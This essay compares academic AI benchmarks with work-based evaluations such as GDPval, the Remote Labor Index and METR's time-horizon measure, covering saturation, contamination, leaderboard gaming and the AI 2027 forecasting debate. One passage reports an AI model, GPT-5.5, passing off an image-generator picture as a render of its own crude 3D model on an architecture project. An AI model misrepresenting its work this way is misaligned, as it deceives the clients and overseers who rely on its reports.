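# Do economically grounded evaluations like GDPval measure AI progress better than academic benchmarks?

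## What a measure of AI progress must do, and how academic benchmarks fare

Researchers track AI progress mainly through benchmarks, standard tests that many models take under similar rules. The older and more common kind is the academic benchmark, a fixed set of exam-style questions or puzzles with checkable answers. A newer kind, the work-based evaluation, uses tasks taken from or modeled on paid work; OpenAI's GDPval is a prominent example. Work-based evaluations are appealing largely because models have reached high scores on one academic benchmark after another, sometimes within months, but those scores have not translated neatly into economic effects. Tests based on paid work may give a more accurate picture of progress.

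Whether economically grounded evaluations measure AI progress better than academic benchmarks depends on what the measure is for. They can be compared on four criteria, and a measure can do well on some but badly on others. Construct validity is how far a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts an outcome outside the test. Resistance to gaming is how hard it is to raise a score without building a better model, which matters because developers advertise their scores and so have a reason to inflate them. Finally, a test needs questions that the best models still get wrong.

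Even on a test that meets all four, a percentage point does not represent a fixed amount of improvement. On a test with 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones of nearly equal difficulty, a model that has mastered the easy half could improve a great deal without gaining a point, then improve slightly and gain 50. Its score would still rank it correctly against weaker models, but the size of the jump would reveal little about how much better it had become. Benchmark scores are therefore decent evidence of which of two models is stronger, but poor evidence of whether AI progress is speeding up, because for that each point would have to represent the same amount of improvement.

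### How exams fill up

A test is saturated when top models score so high that it no longer separates them. Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) traces the usual path to saturation on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from history to genetics. When the test came out in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 led with 43.9%, against 25% for random guessing. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. That left scores little room to rise, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and no model can get much past 93% without cheating.

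Models have approached the maximum score faster on harder tests. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. In *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, henry (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet QbitAI that the model had solved the last unsolved problem.

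ARC-AGI-3 went from launch to a perfect score in eight months. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which a player must explore, work out the goal and plan a route to it. People can solve all of the games. Leading models scored under 1% in March 2026. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one. Faisal (2026) also stressed in *ARC Prize 2026* that the perfect score came on the adapted setup.

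The two runs of one model that differed by 30 points used different setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers the previous model, explains both. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in July. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the official setup, even though it had already solved the long-open cycle double cover conjecture in mathematics.

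Both setups are defensible. The standard one tests all models under the same rule, and the adapted one is closer to how a developer would want its model to run. But moving from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 added under 8 points on the standard setup, far less than changing the software around the model did, so an ARC-AGI-3 score reported without its setup is close to meaningless. The critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the success impressive but no proof of general intelligence, and suspected that open-ended real-world tasks would still bring "loads of problems".

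Some academic benchmarks still leave models room to improve. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, models scored between 4.6% and 27.5% on counting. Before GPT-6 Astra was added, all eight models had failed 461 of the 2,876 items on each of three runs. People have to keep writing new tests to maintain that room, and they can use problems nobody has solved yet. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced 68 mathematical problems that were open as of August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget, working from statements written for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

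### Do the questions measure what they claim to?

A model can also score well from memory if its training data contained the test questions or close copies of them, a problem known as contamination. This can happen without bad faith, since developers collect training data from the internet, where popular benchmarks circulate.

One way to detect contamination is to write a new test with the same topics, format and difficulty, and give both versions to the same models. A model that has learned the answers rather than the skill should score lower on the new test. The difficulty must match, because a harder test would lower scores by itself. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) discusses the example of GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. Models scored significantly lower on a fresh set of similar questions, and the paper concludes that contamination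 had probably helped to raise scores over time.

They also described a slower process that requires no leak. When a field spends years trying to improve on one benchmark, the methods that survive are those that suit it. A parallel test in the same style would probably miss much of this effect, because its questions would suit the same methods.

GSM8K was only their worked example. The main part of the study was a systematic review. From 46,114 papers at six leading conferences, the most recent from 2024, the team selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, and 29 experts coded how each one worked. The weak spots were basic:

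- 78.2% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
- 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure of that ability.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- Under 10% used complete real-world tasks.

About 39% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever questions were easy to obtain, which can distort results in ways that are hard to see from the score. For example, AIME, a school mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to handle. Bean and colleagues pointed out that a model's result on those questions would not predict its performance with larger numbers.

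The review's percentages are imprecise. When a second reviewer coded a sample of 46 papers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which include some of the most influential ones. Still, the figure for real-world tasks would be low even after allowing for considerable coding error, and it is the review's strongest argument for building tests from work. The other failings are not specific to exams, since a work-based evaluation can also be vague about what it measures and lack error bars.

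### Right once, or right every time

Most headline scores are averages of single attempts at many questions. That average is the wrong measure for someone who wants to hand over a task without checking the result. If a model answers correctly 97% of the time and its mistakes fall at random, it will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this gap on questions that people find easy. One prompt asks how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google team wrote 544 prompts in families of four close variants and gave them to 18 models. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated runs and across the variants in a family. The best score on this stricter test was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's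 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributed to GPT-6.2 Astra. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less on visual questions than on text.

These figures don't give the error rate on easy questions in general, because the team kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had already failed it in four tries and a failure would look absurd to an onlooker. The exam does show that the same models, on the same questions, can look nearly perfect under one scoring rule and clearly fall short under another. Since it is still an academic benchmark, it also shows that such exams can measure poor reliability when they are designed to.

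### Letting users vote

LMArena's leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, ranks models by visitors' votes instead of a fixed answer key. A visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, then turns millions of these votes into one score per model. On the usual Elo-style scale, the predicted chance that a model with score A beats one with score B is 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), so a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the time. Visitors keep supplying new prompts, and scores have no maximum because models are compared with one another rather than graded on a set list of questions.

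The site proved vulnerable to gaming. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many private variants of a model on the site and published only the score of the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 such variants before launching Llama 4. Every score contains some luck, so the highest of many scores will, on average, overstate the true level. To test this, the team submitted two identical copies of one model. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

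Access to data was uneven as well. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated stand-in for the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers disclosed that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

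LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of that paper. LMArena wrote that any developer may test variants before release, under a policy public since March 2024, and that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping error margins. It also argued that gains on ArenaHard may not carry over to human votes, because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge. LMArena said the benefit from picking the best variant was small, at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and shrank to nothing as new votes came in.

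LMArena's argument about the size of that benefit is more convincing than the paper's. The paper's estimate came from a simulation that assumed how much quality varies between variants, and it gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Eleven points would mean winning roughly 52% of votes instead of 50%. But LMArena's point about overlapping margins is weaker than it looks, because a developer who picks the highest score is exploiting random variation. New votes will correct for luck, but not for a model's adjustment to what Arena voters like. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first response, a tweet, had skipped the question of cherry-picking. In its longer reply, LMArena promised to start treating a released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in if the developer tested more than 10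 variants in parallel.

As in this episode, models can score higher on any test that relies on human preference, including GDPval, by pleasing the graders without doing better work.

### What exams still do well

Still, an answer key has advantages. A computer can mark answers instantly, and even two people who distrust each other will get the same result. Running the models can be expensive (GPT-6 Astra's best run on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup cost about $26,000), but nobody has to pay experts to judge the output. Tests that compare models with human workers cost far more. Lee calculated that METR, a group that times programmers on software tasks, would pay at least $8,000 for one person to complete one 160-hour task.

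Exams also make models easy to compare, at least until the exams saturate. The Epoch Capabilities Index is meant to keep comparison possible after that by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and assumes that the model's score will be 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))). It then finds the values that best fit all known scores at once. MMLU is too easy to separate the models of 2026, and FrontierMath would have been too hard to separate those of 2020, but the index can still place both groups on one scale because models released in between have taken overlapping sets of tests.

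The result is a single scale with no fixed ceiling, but the distances between models on it depend on the assumed curve. On a given benchmark, going from 97% to 98% counts for about ten times as much as going from 50% to 51%. Other S-shaped curves could fit the same scores but would space the models differently. New benchmarks can also distort the trend, such as when their designers concentrate on whatever the latest models are good at.

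A single number also hides differences in what models are good at, so small gaps on the index mean little. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but Fable led 167 to 164 on software benchmarks alone. Epoch AI's brief of 11 November 2026 gave GPT-6 Astra 169 and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174.

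The best evidence that exam scores predict anything else comes from mathematics, where solutions to famous open problems followed rising scores on hard problems such as FrontierMath's. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Mathematics is a favourable case, because an open conjecture is more like an exam question than most jobs are. The task is clearly stated, and a proof is either right or wrong. The solutions also did not always come after the highest scores. GPT-5.6 Sol had settled the cycle double cover conjecture by July, two months before GPT-6 Astra saturated FrontierMath's Tier 4, and while Sol's official score on a set of puzzle games was still low enough to baffle its developer.

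## Tests built from paid work

Most paid work ends in a document, a spreadsheet or a design instead of a proof, and someone has to decide whether it is good enough. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts in 44 occupations to compare AI models' work with a human expert's, without telling them which was which.

The OpenAI team argued that adoption data arrive too late to show what AI can do. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread, because firms and regulators first had to change how they worked. Testing models directly on work tasks should give earlier evidence. That is a good reason to run such tests, but high scores combined with low adoption are hard to interpret. Adoption may be slow, or the test may have left out whatever makes the real job hard.

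### How GDPval works

The researchers started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector they chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages, up to a maximum of five. They had GPT-4o classify every task listed for an occupation in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by factors including importance and frequency. The final 44 occupations include lawyers, registered nurses, mechanical engineers and private detectives. Workers in these occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

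Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable the expert produced. Reviewers checked each task five times on average. OpenAI released 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and the published scores are based on these. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts compared each attempt with the human deliverable.

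Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated as good as or better than the expert's. OpenAI's own models improved from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5 in little over a year, measured by the win rate that the paper uses for its cost estimates, which it defines without ties.

Newer scores are hard to compare with these because they come from different graders. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran GLM 5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on the same 220 tasks. It won or tied on 128 of them (58%) against experts working without AI. Another AI model graded the results, and it agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons. According to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, Claude Opus 5 scored 1,861 Elo points, over 100 more than Claude Fable 5, on GDPval-AA, a variant run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Patwardhan and colleagues had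 suggested that GDPval never has to saturate, since stronger models could replace the human baseline. An Elo ranking of models avoids saturation, but it no longer measures how the models compare with professionals, which was the reason for building the test.

### What a 90-fold speed advantage is worth

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), which announced GDPval, reported that the models were roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts, but noted that this excluded the time people spend checking and using the output. Most of the advantage disappears in the GDPval paper's appendix, which accounts for the checking.

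Suppose an expert gives a task to GPT-5, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result is not good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H,

where M is the model's time, R the review time, w the model's win rate and H the time the expert needs alone. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the expert, so M was about 4.5 minutes, and w was 0.39. That gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The 90-fold advantage has become a 1.12-fold one.

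The expert breaks even when w × H equals M + R, which here requires a win rate of about 28%. GPT-4o fell well short of that, so using it would have slowed the expert down. Even a model that won every comparison would make the work only 3.6 times faster if review still took 109 minutes. Further speedup would have to come mostly from faster review rather than faster models.

The formula probably understates the time GPT-5 saves, because it assumes that every losing deliverable is redone from scratch. Other experts most often rated GPT-5's losing deliverables "acceptable but subpar", and rated only about 29% of them as bad or worse. If the expert redid just those, the expected time would be about 185 minutes, a 2.2-fold gain, but some weaker work would be accepted. On the other hand, the formula assumes that reviewers catch every bad deliverable, and it leaves out the harm from a disastrous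 one that they miss.

The human times are also uncertain. Experts reported how long they took and other professionals checked those times, but the paper gives the average for the same 220 tasks as 404 minutes (6.7 hours) in one place and 9.49 hours in another. With the longer time, GPT-5's gain would be 1.24-fold and the break-even win rate about 20%. I would not rely much on the second digit of any of these ratios.

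### How well the criticisms of GDPval hold up

GDPval describes every task fully and gives the model no chance to ask questions or revise after feedback. Professionals rated 89% of the tasks as specified about as clearly as real ones, but much professional work happens before there is a clear request. To test the effect of giving less context, the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The criticism that GDPval omits this part of the work is right. OpenAI accepts it and has promised versions with more interaction and ambiguity.

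GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. These could be what keeps AI from being useful at work. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to simulate workers in hundreds of occupations and estimate, step by step, how much time a chatbot would save them. Apart from limits inherent to chatbots, such as the inability to do physical work, the main obstacles were privacy and proprietary systems. Simulated workers are weak evidence about real ones, but the result suggests that a model could do very well on GDPval and save much less time in an actual office than its score would suggest.

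Two expert graders judging the same deliverable agreed only 71% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when just one of them calls a tie. Two people choosing "better" or "worse" by coin flip would agree 50% of the time, so a single verdict is weak evidence. Each model's average score is much more reliable because it pools up to 1,980 comparisons, and random disagreements mostly cancel out.

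Pooling grades does not remove preferences that the graders share, as with the voters on LMArena. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. When the researchers prompted GPT-5 to check its layouts, the black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Clients care about layout, so this change improved the product, but it is not evidence of better legal or financial judgment.

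OpenAI grades its own models on GDPval, so the results could be biased. It published a ranking with a competitor's model on top, which is decent evidence against crude favoritism. But OpenAI also trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval, and its performance improved. The company's automated grader, itself built on GPT-5, agreed less well with human experts when it assessed strong OpenAI models, though OpenAI recommends using human graders instead. Keeping 1,100 tasks private prevents other developers from training on them, but OpenAI still could.

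The choice of human baseline may matter more than any of this. Zeinali and colleagues also compared GLM 5.2 with experts who used AI. Those experts took about 23% less time than unaided experts, and GLM 5.2 matched or beat their work only about half as often as it did the unaided experts' work. A model can therefore reach "expert level" on GDPval and still perform well below an expert who uses AI.

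### Whole projects from freelancers

OpenAI researchers had already tried to score models in dollars. SWE-Lancer, released earlier in 2025, tested whether models could earn $1 million from freelance software jobs with real payouts. A score in dollars is easy to understand, but the test covered only software.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work. The team, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, bought past projects from freelancers, including the original brief, the input files and the finished work. They discarded unsuitable projects and kept 240 in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. For each project, three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of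 projects that pass by majority vote.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. It would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so the projects it completed paid less on average than the rest.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on | 220 public tasks | 230 private projects |
| Source | Tasks that experts wrote from their own work | Projects that freelancers had completed |
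| Average human time | About 7 to 9 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Average time to judge a result | 109 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Best score, autumn 2025 (wins and ties) | 47.6% | 2.5% |

Since both tests count a tie with the human as a success, the scoring rule cannot explain the gap. Task length doesn't clearly explain it either. Models won less often on longer GDPval tasks, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that newer models did about as well on long Remote Labor Index projects as on short ones. The models failed to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but finished in minutes some coding jobs that take people hours.

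The kind of work seems to matter more. Many of the freelance projects require an agent to operate design, video or audio software and look at or listen to the result. GDPval has some tasks like that, but many more of its tasks produce text, slides or spreadsheets. The freelance projects also require an agent to deliver the whole project. In the first round, 36% of AI deliverables were incomplete and 18% contained corrupted files, faults that a test of separate skills could easily miss.

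Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on the Remote Labor Index, against 71% on GDPval, but the higher figure isn't a real advantage because agreement is easy when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The first results were convincing because so many of the failures were obvious, such as an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. Agreement will become a more meaningful check as models produce more work that is nearly good enough.

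By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had already reached an automation rate of 15.8%. This was partly due to better models, but the Center for AI Safety had also improved the setup by giving agents up to 24 hours per project, over 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticized drafts until it approved them or the money ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, not far below the $200 that a human had charged for the median project. The automation rate measures whether the AI can do the job but not how much it costs, which a client would also want to know.

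Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for that model, released in November 2026, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The best score has risen in thirteen months from near zero to the middle of the scale, where a test separates models best. Another year of similar gains would give the index the same saturation problem as the exams.

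### What these tests leave out about risk

Experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables on GDPval as catastrophic, meaning that using them would be harmful or dangerously wrong. A wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud would count. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so catastrophic failures made up just under 2% of all its deliverables. Employers should worry about that rate, but it measures bad work and reveals almost nothing about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, break into a network or escape its operators' control.

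The two kinds of risk may well move in opposite directions, because a more capable model should make fewer disastrous mistakes on ordinary tasks but may also be more useful to an attacker. GDPval chose its occupations by wages and the Remote Labor Index took its projects from a freelance market, so neither had any reason to test for dangerous abilities. Developers have to test for those separately. Anthropic's results for Fable 5.2 list cybersecurity and protein design apart from knowledge work, with scores from Mythos 5.2, the version for vetted users.

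Work-based tests can accidentally reveal misconduct. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model of a bathroom, then submitted an attractive picture from an image generator as if it were a render of that model. In the automation rate, this counts as a failed project, just as a corrupted file would. Someone studying whether models deceive their users would want to count it separately.

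### Rubrics, weights and AI judges

Companies that sell data or analysis have also built tests based on paid work. Mercor, which recruits professionals to help train AI models, publishes the AI Productivity Index. Mercor profits when developers decide their models need more expert data, so it has a commercial interest in finding gaps in the models' abilities. The research firm SemiAnalysis built a test called GDPx but rejected weighting it by GDP. The best score on GDPx was 12%.

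GDPval uses GDP to choose sectors, but it gives every occupation the same number of tasks and does not weight its scores by GDP. Applying Zeinali and colleagues' GDP-based weights to GLM 5.2's results leaves its rate of wins and ties unchanged at 58%. The test's contents and its criteria for a pass affect the score far more.

Rubrics can make work look closer to finished than it is. When Epoch AI tried to automate some of its own work, one output satisfied 65% of the rubric items but still failed the task. Mazeika and colleagues dropped detailed rubrics because they found that a design could meet the listed requirements and still fall below professional standards. The scoring method can also change which model ranks higher. On AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 beat Opus 5.5 on the rubric, 66.1% to 61.2%, but lost on Elo, 1,785 to 1,800.

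Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index. It calibrated the judge on older models, whose work human evaluators had passed 3.3% of the time. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, whereas humans scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. It had trouble operating the professional software needed to inspect the files, so it missed faults like the fake render. It still ranked the models almost correctly, so it was more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how good they are.

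### Do occupation tests add anything?

Ordinary benchmarks might be enough for ranking models, even though their coverage is lopsided. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes to topics such as mathematics and coding, while the related occupations account for 3.5% of US jobs. A lopsided test can still predict performance elsewhere if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at most things.

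For each of 43 of GDPval's 44 occupations, Wan and colleagues had one language model write 50 questions that a worker might ask a chatbot, and another judge the answers. They estimate that the questions cost less than $1,000 to produce and GDPval's tasks at least $500,000, though they have low to medium confidence in the second figure. They then compared model rankings on these questions and on GDPval within each occupation. The average correlation was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

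They also checked whether generic benchmarks could predict the GDPval scores equally well. The occupation-specific tests did as well or better in most cases, but only seven of nine results were statistically significant. Because there were at most ten models to rank, I read this as a modest advantage for tailoring questions to an occupation. This fits their finding that models ranked in a similar order across most of the work activities they tested.

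So someone choosing a model for legal work would lose fairly little by looking at general benchmarks first. GDPval's expense is easier to justify for testing whether the best model's finished brief is as good as a lawyer's. Wan and colleagues' questions don't test this, because their judge compared each model's answers with those of an older model, o3-mini, rather than with a professional's work.

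## Task time horizons and how they compare with real software work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index report the share of tasks that a model passes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR and some AI companies have also measured how AI performs on real software work, so these estimates can be checked against more evidence than most work-based scores can.

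### How METR finds a time horizon

METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow attempt can't distort much. Where reliable times are missing, METR uses estimates. The model then attempts each task six times, and a program marks the results. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

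P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(b × log₂(t/h)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length.

A hypothetical model has a 50% success rate on 4-hour tasks, which is its horizon, and a slope of 0.6. A 1-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 77%. An 8-hour task is one doubling longer, so the predicted rate is 1 / (1 + e^0.6), or about 35%. The predicted rate reaches 80% about 2.3 doublings below 4 hours, so a user who needs 80% success rather than 50% would put the same model's horizon at roughly 48 minutes.

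A model's success rate on individual tasks near its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR introduced the time horizon measure in March 2025 to explain why models that did very well on exams could not reliably do the work of a remote assistant. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time a task takes people strongly predicted whether a model would complete it. The models of the day almost always completed tasks that took people under 4 minutes, and rarely completed those that took over 4 hours. METR therefore thinks one scale can cover models built years apart, since GPT-2 and a current model each have some task length at which they fail half the time.

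METR also warns that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a day of anyone's job. The human times come from people with little context, such as a new hire or a freelancer, and an employee who knows the project may need far less time. The tasks are also unusually tidy, because they are self-contained, a program can score them, and nobody has to consult a colleague. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than by automatic tests.

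### A faster trend, measured less precisely

METR's March 2025 data showed the time horizon of frontier models doubling about every 7 months from 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Recent growth looked faster, but the trend since 2019 barely changed, partly because METR reused the first suite's estimates for the oldest models.

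| Models released | Doubling time, first suite | Doubling time, January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

When METR changed its tasks, its time horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The measured doubling time therefore depends partly on which tasks are included, although the new figures lie within the old error margins.

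The larger suite soon ran short of difficult tasks too. It had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. This is another form of saturation, because when a model passes nearly every task, there are few failures to use in estimating the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

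*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated for the November update that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year. The 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months corresponds to between about fiftyfold and fivefold growth, so the update is good evidence of rapid progress but leaves the horizon a year from now very uncertain. METR had added much longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for these were estimates (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

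METR found models weaker at work that requires judgment, where feedback is slow or unclear. In one test, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the staff found none of the evaluations useful, although the best recent models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest when a program can check them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures focused on programming and mathematics, and cautioned that this might not extend to work that is harder to check. The 3.6-month figure probably overstates the pace for such work, but METR has too few judgment tasks to estimate by how much.

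### Is each doubling the same size?

On METR's chart, the step from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested whether those steps are equally hard for AI. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship to curve. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks in that range were about equally difficult for AI, so a small improvement could move a model through the whole range quickly.

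The bent curve also predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight one did. The correction changes estimates most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and hardly changes them for the strongest models. The exponential trend remains after the correction, and the paper does not dispute it. But the line may not stay straight beyond the present range of tasks. If 100-hour tasks are barely harder for AI than 30-hour ones, horizons could jump without much improvement in the models.

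The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried that uncertainty through to the final estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

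An error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every horizon, so the trend stays the same. Only an error that varies with task length can change the growth rate. For example, ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which the public data can't rule out. Those tasks would then look too short, and horizons would be growing even faster than the chart shows.

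Horizons from different fields are not interchangeable either. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and described the resulting horizons as specific to that benchmark. In some fields, the time a task takes humans may be the wrong scale altogether. METR found that it poorly predicted AI success on questions about videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economic tasks.

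### The argument over AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." The group's forecasters gave substantial weight to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. They argued that a system able to complete a one-year project already has most of the skills needed for a two-year one, so later doublings should be easier.

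If each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, and the first takes D months, then all the doublings together take D + 0.9D + 0.81D + ..., which adds up to 10D months. With a first doubling of 5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. The starting horizon doesn't affect this result, so a model that starts at one second would reach an infinite horizon on the same date as one that starts at one hour.

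The pseudonymous physicist titotal made this a central objection in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The forecasters had chosen the curve and its parameters by argument instead of fitting them to METR's data, and titotal showed that the curve matched past horizons poorly when extended backward. A graph the group had shared publicly also did not come from the model it was supposed to illustrate. Eli Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, a fellow author of the scenario. They accepted some errors, promised to fix most of them and paid titotal a $500 bounty, but maintained that superhuman AI coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland later added that the corrections might move their median date significantly.

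An infinite time horizon can make sense, since a system that could do anything people can do, at any length, would have no task length at which its success rate fell to 50%. But titotal was right that the choice of curve determined much of the conclusion. Better data have not settled the curve's shape. The doubling time has shrunk from 7 months to 3.6, which is about as consistent with a shift to a faster exponential as with a curve that keeps accelerating.

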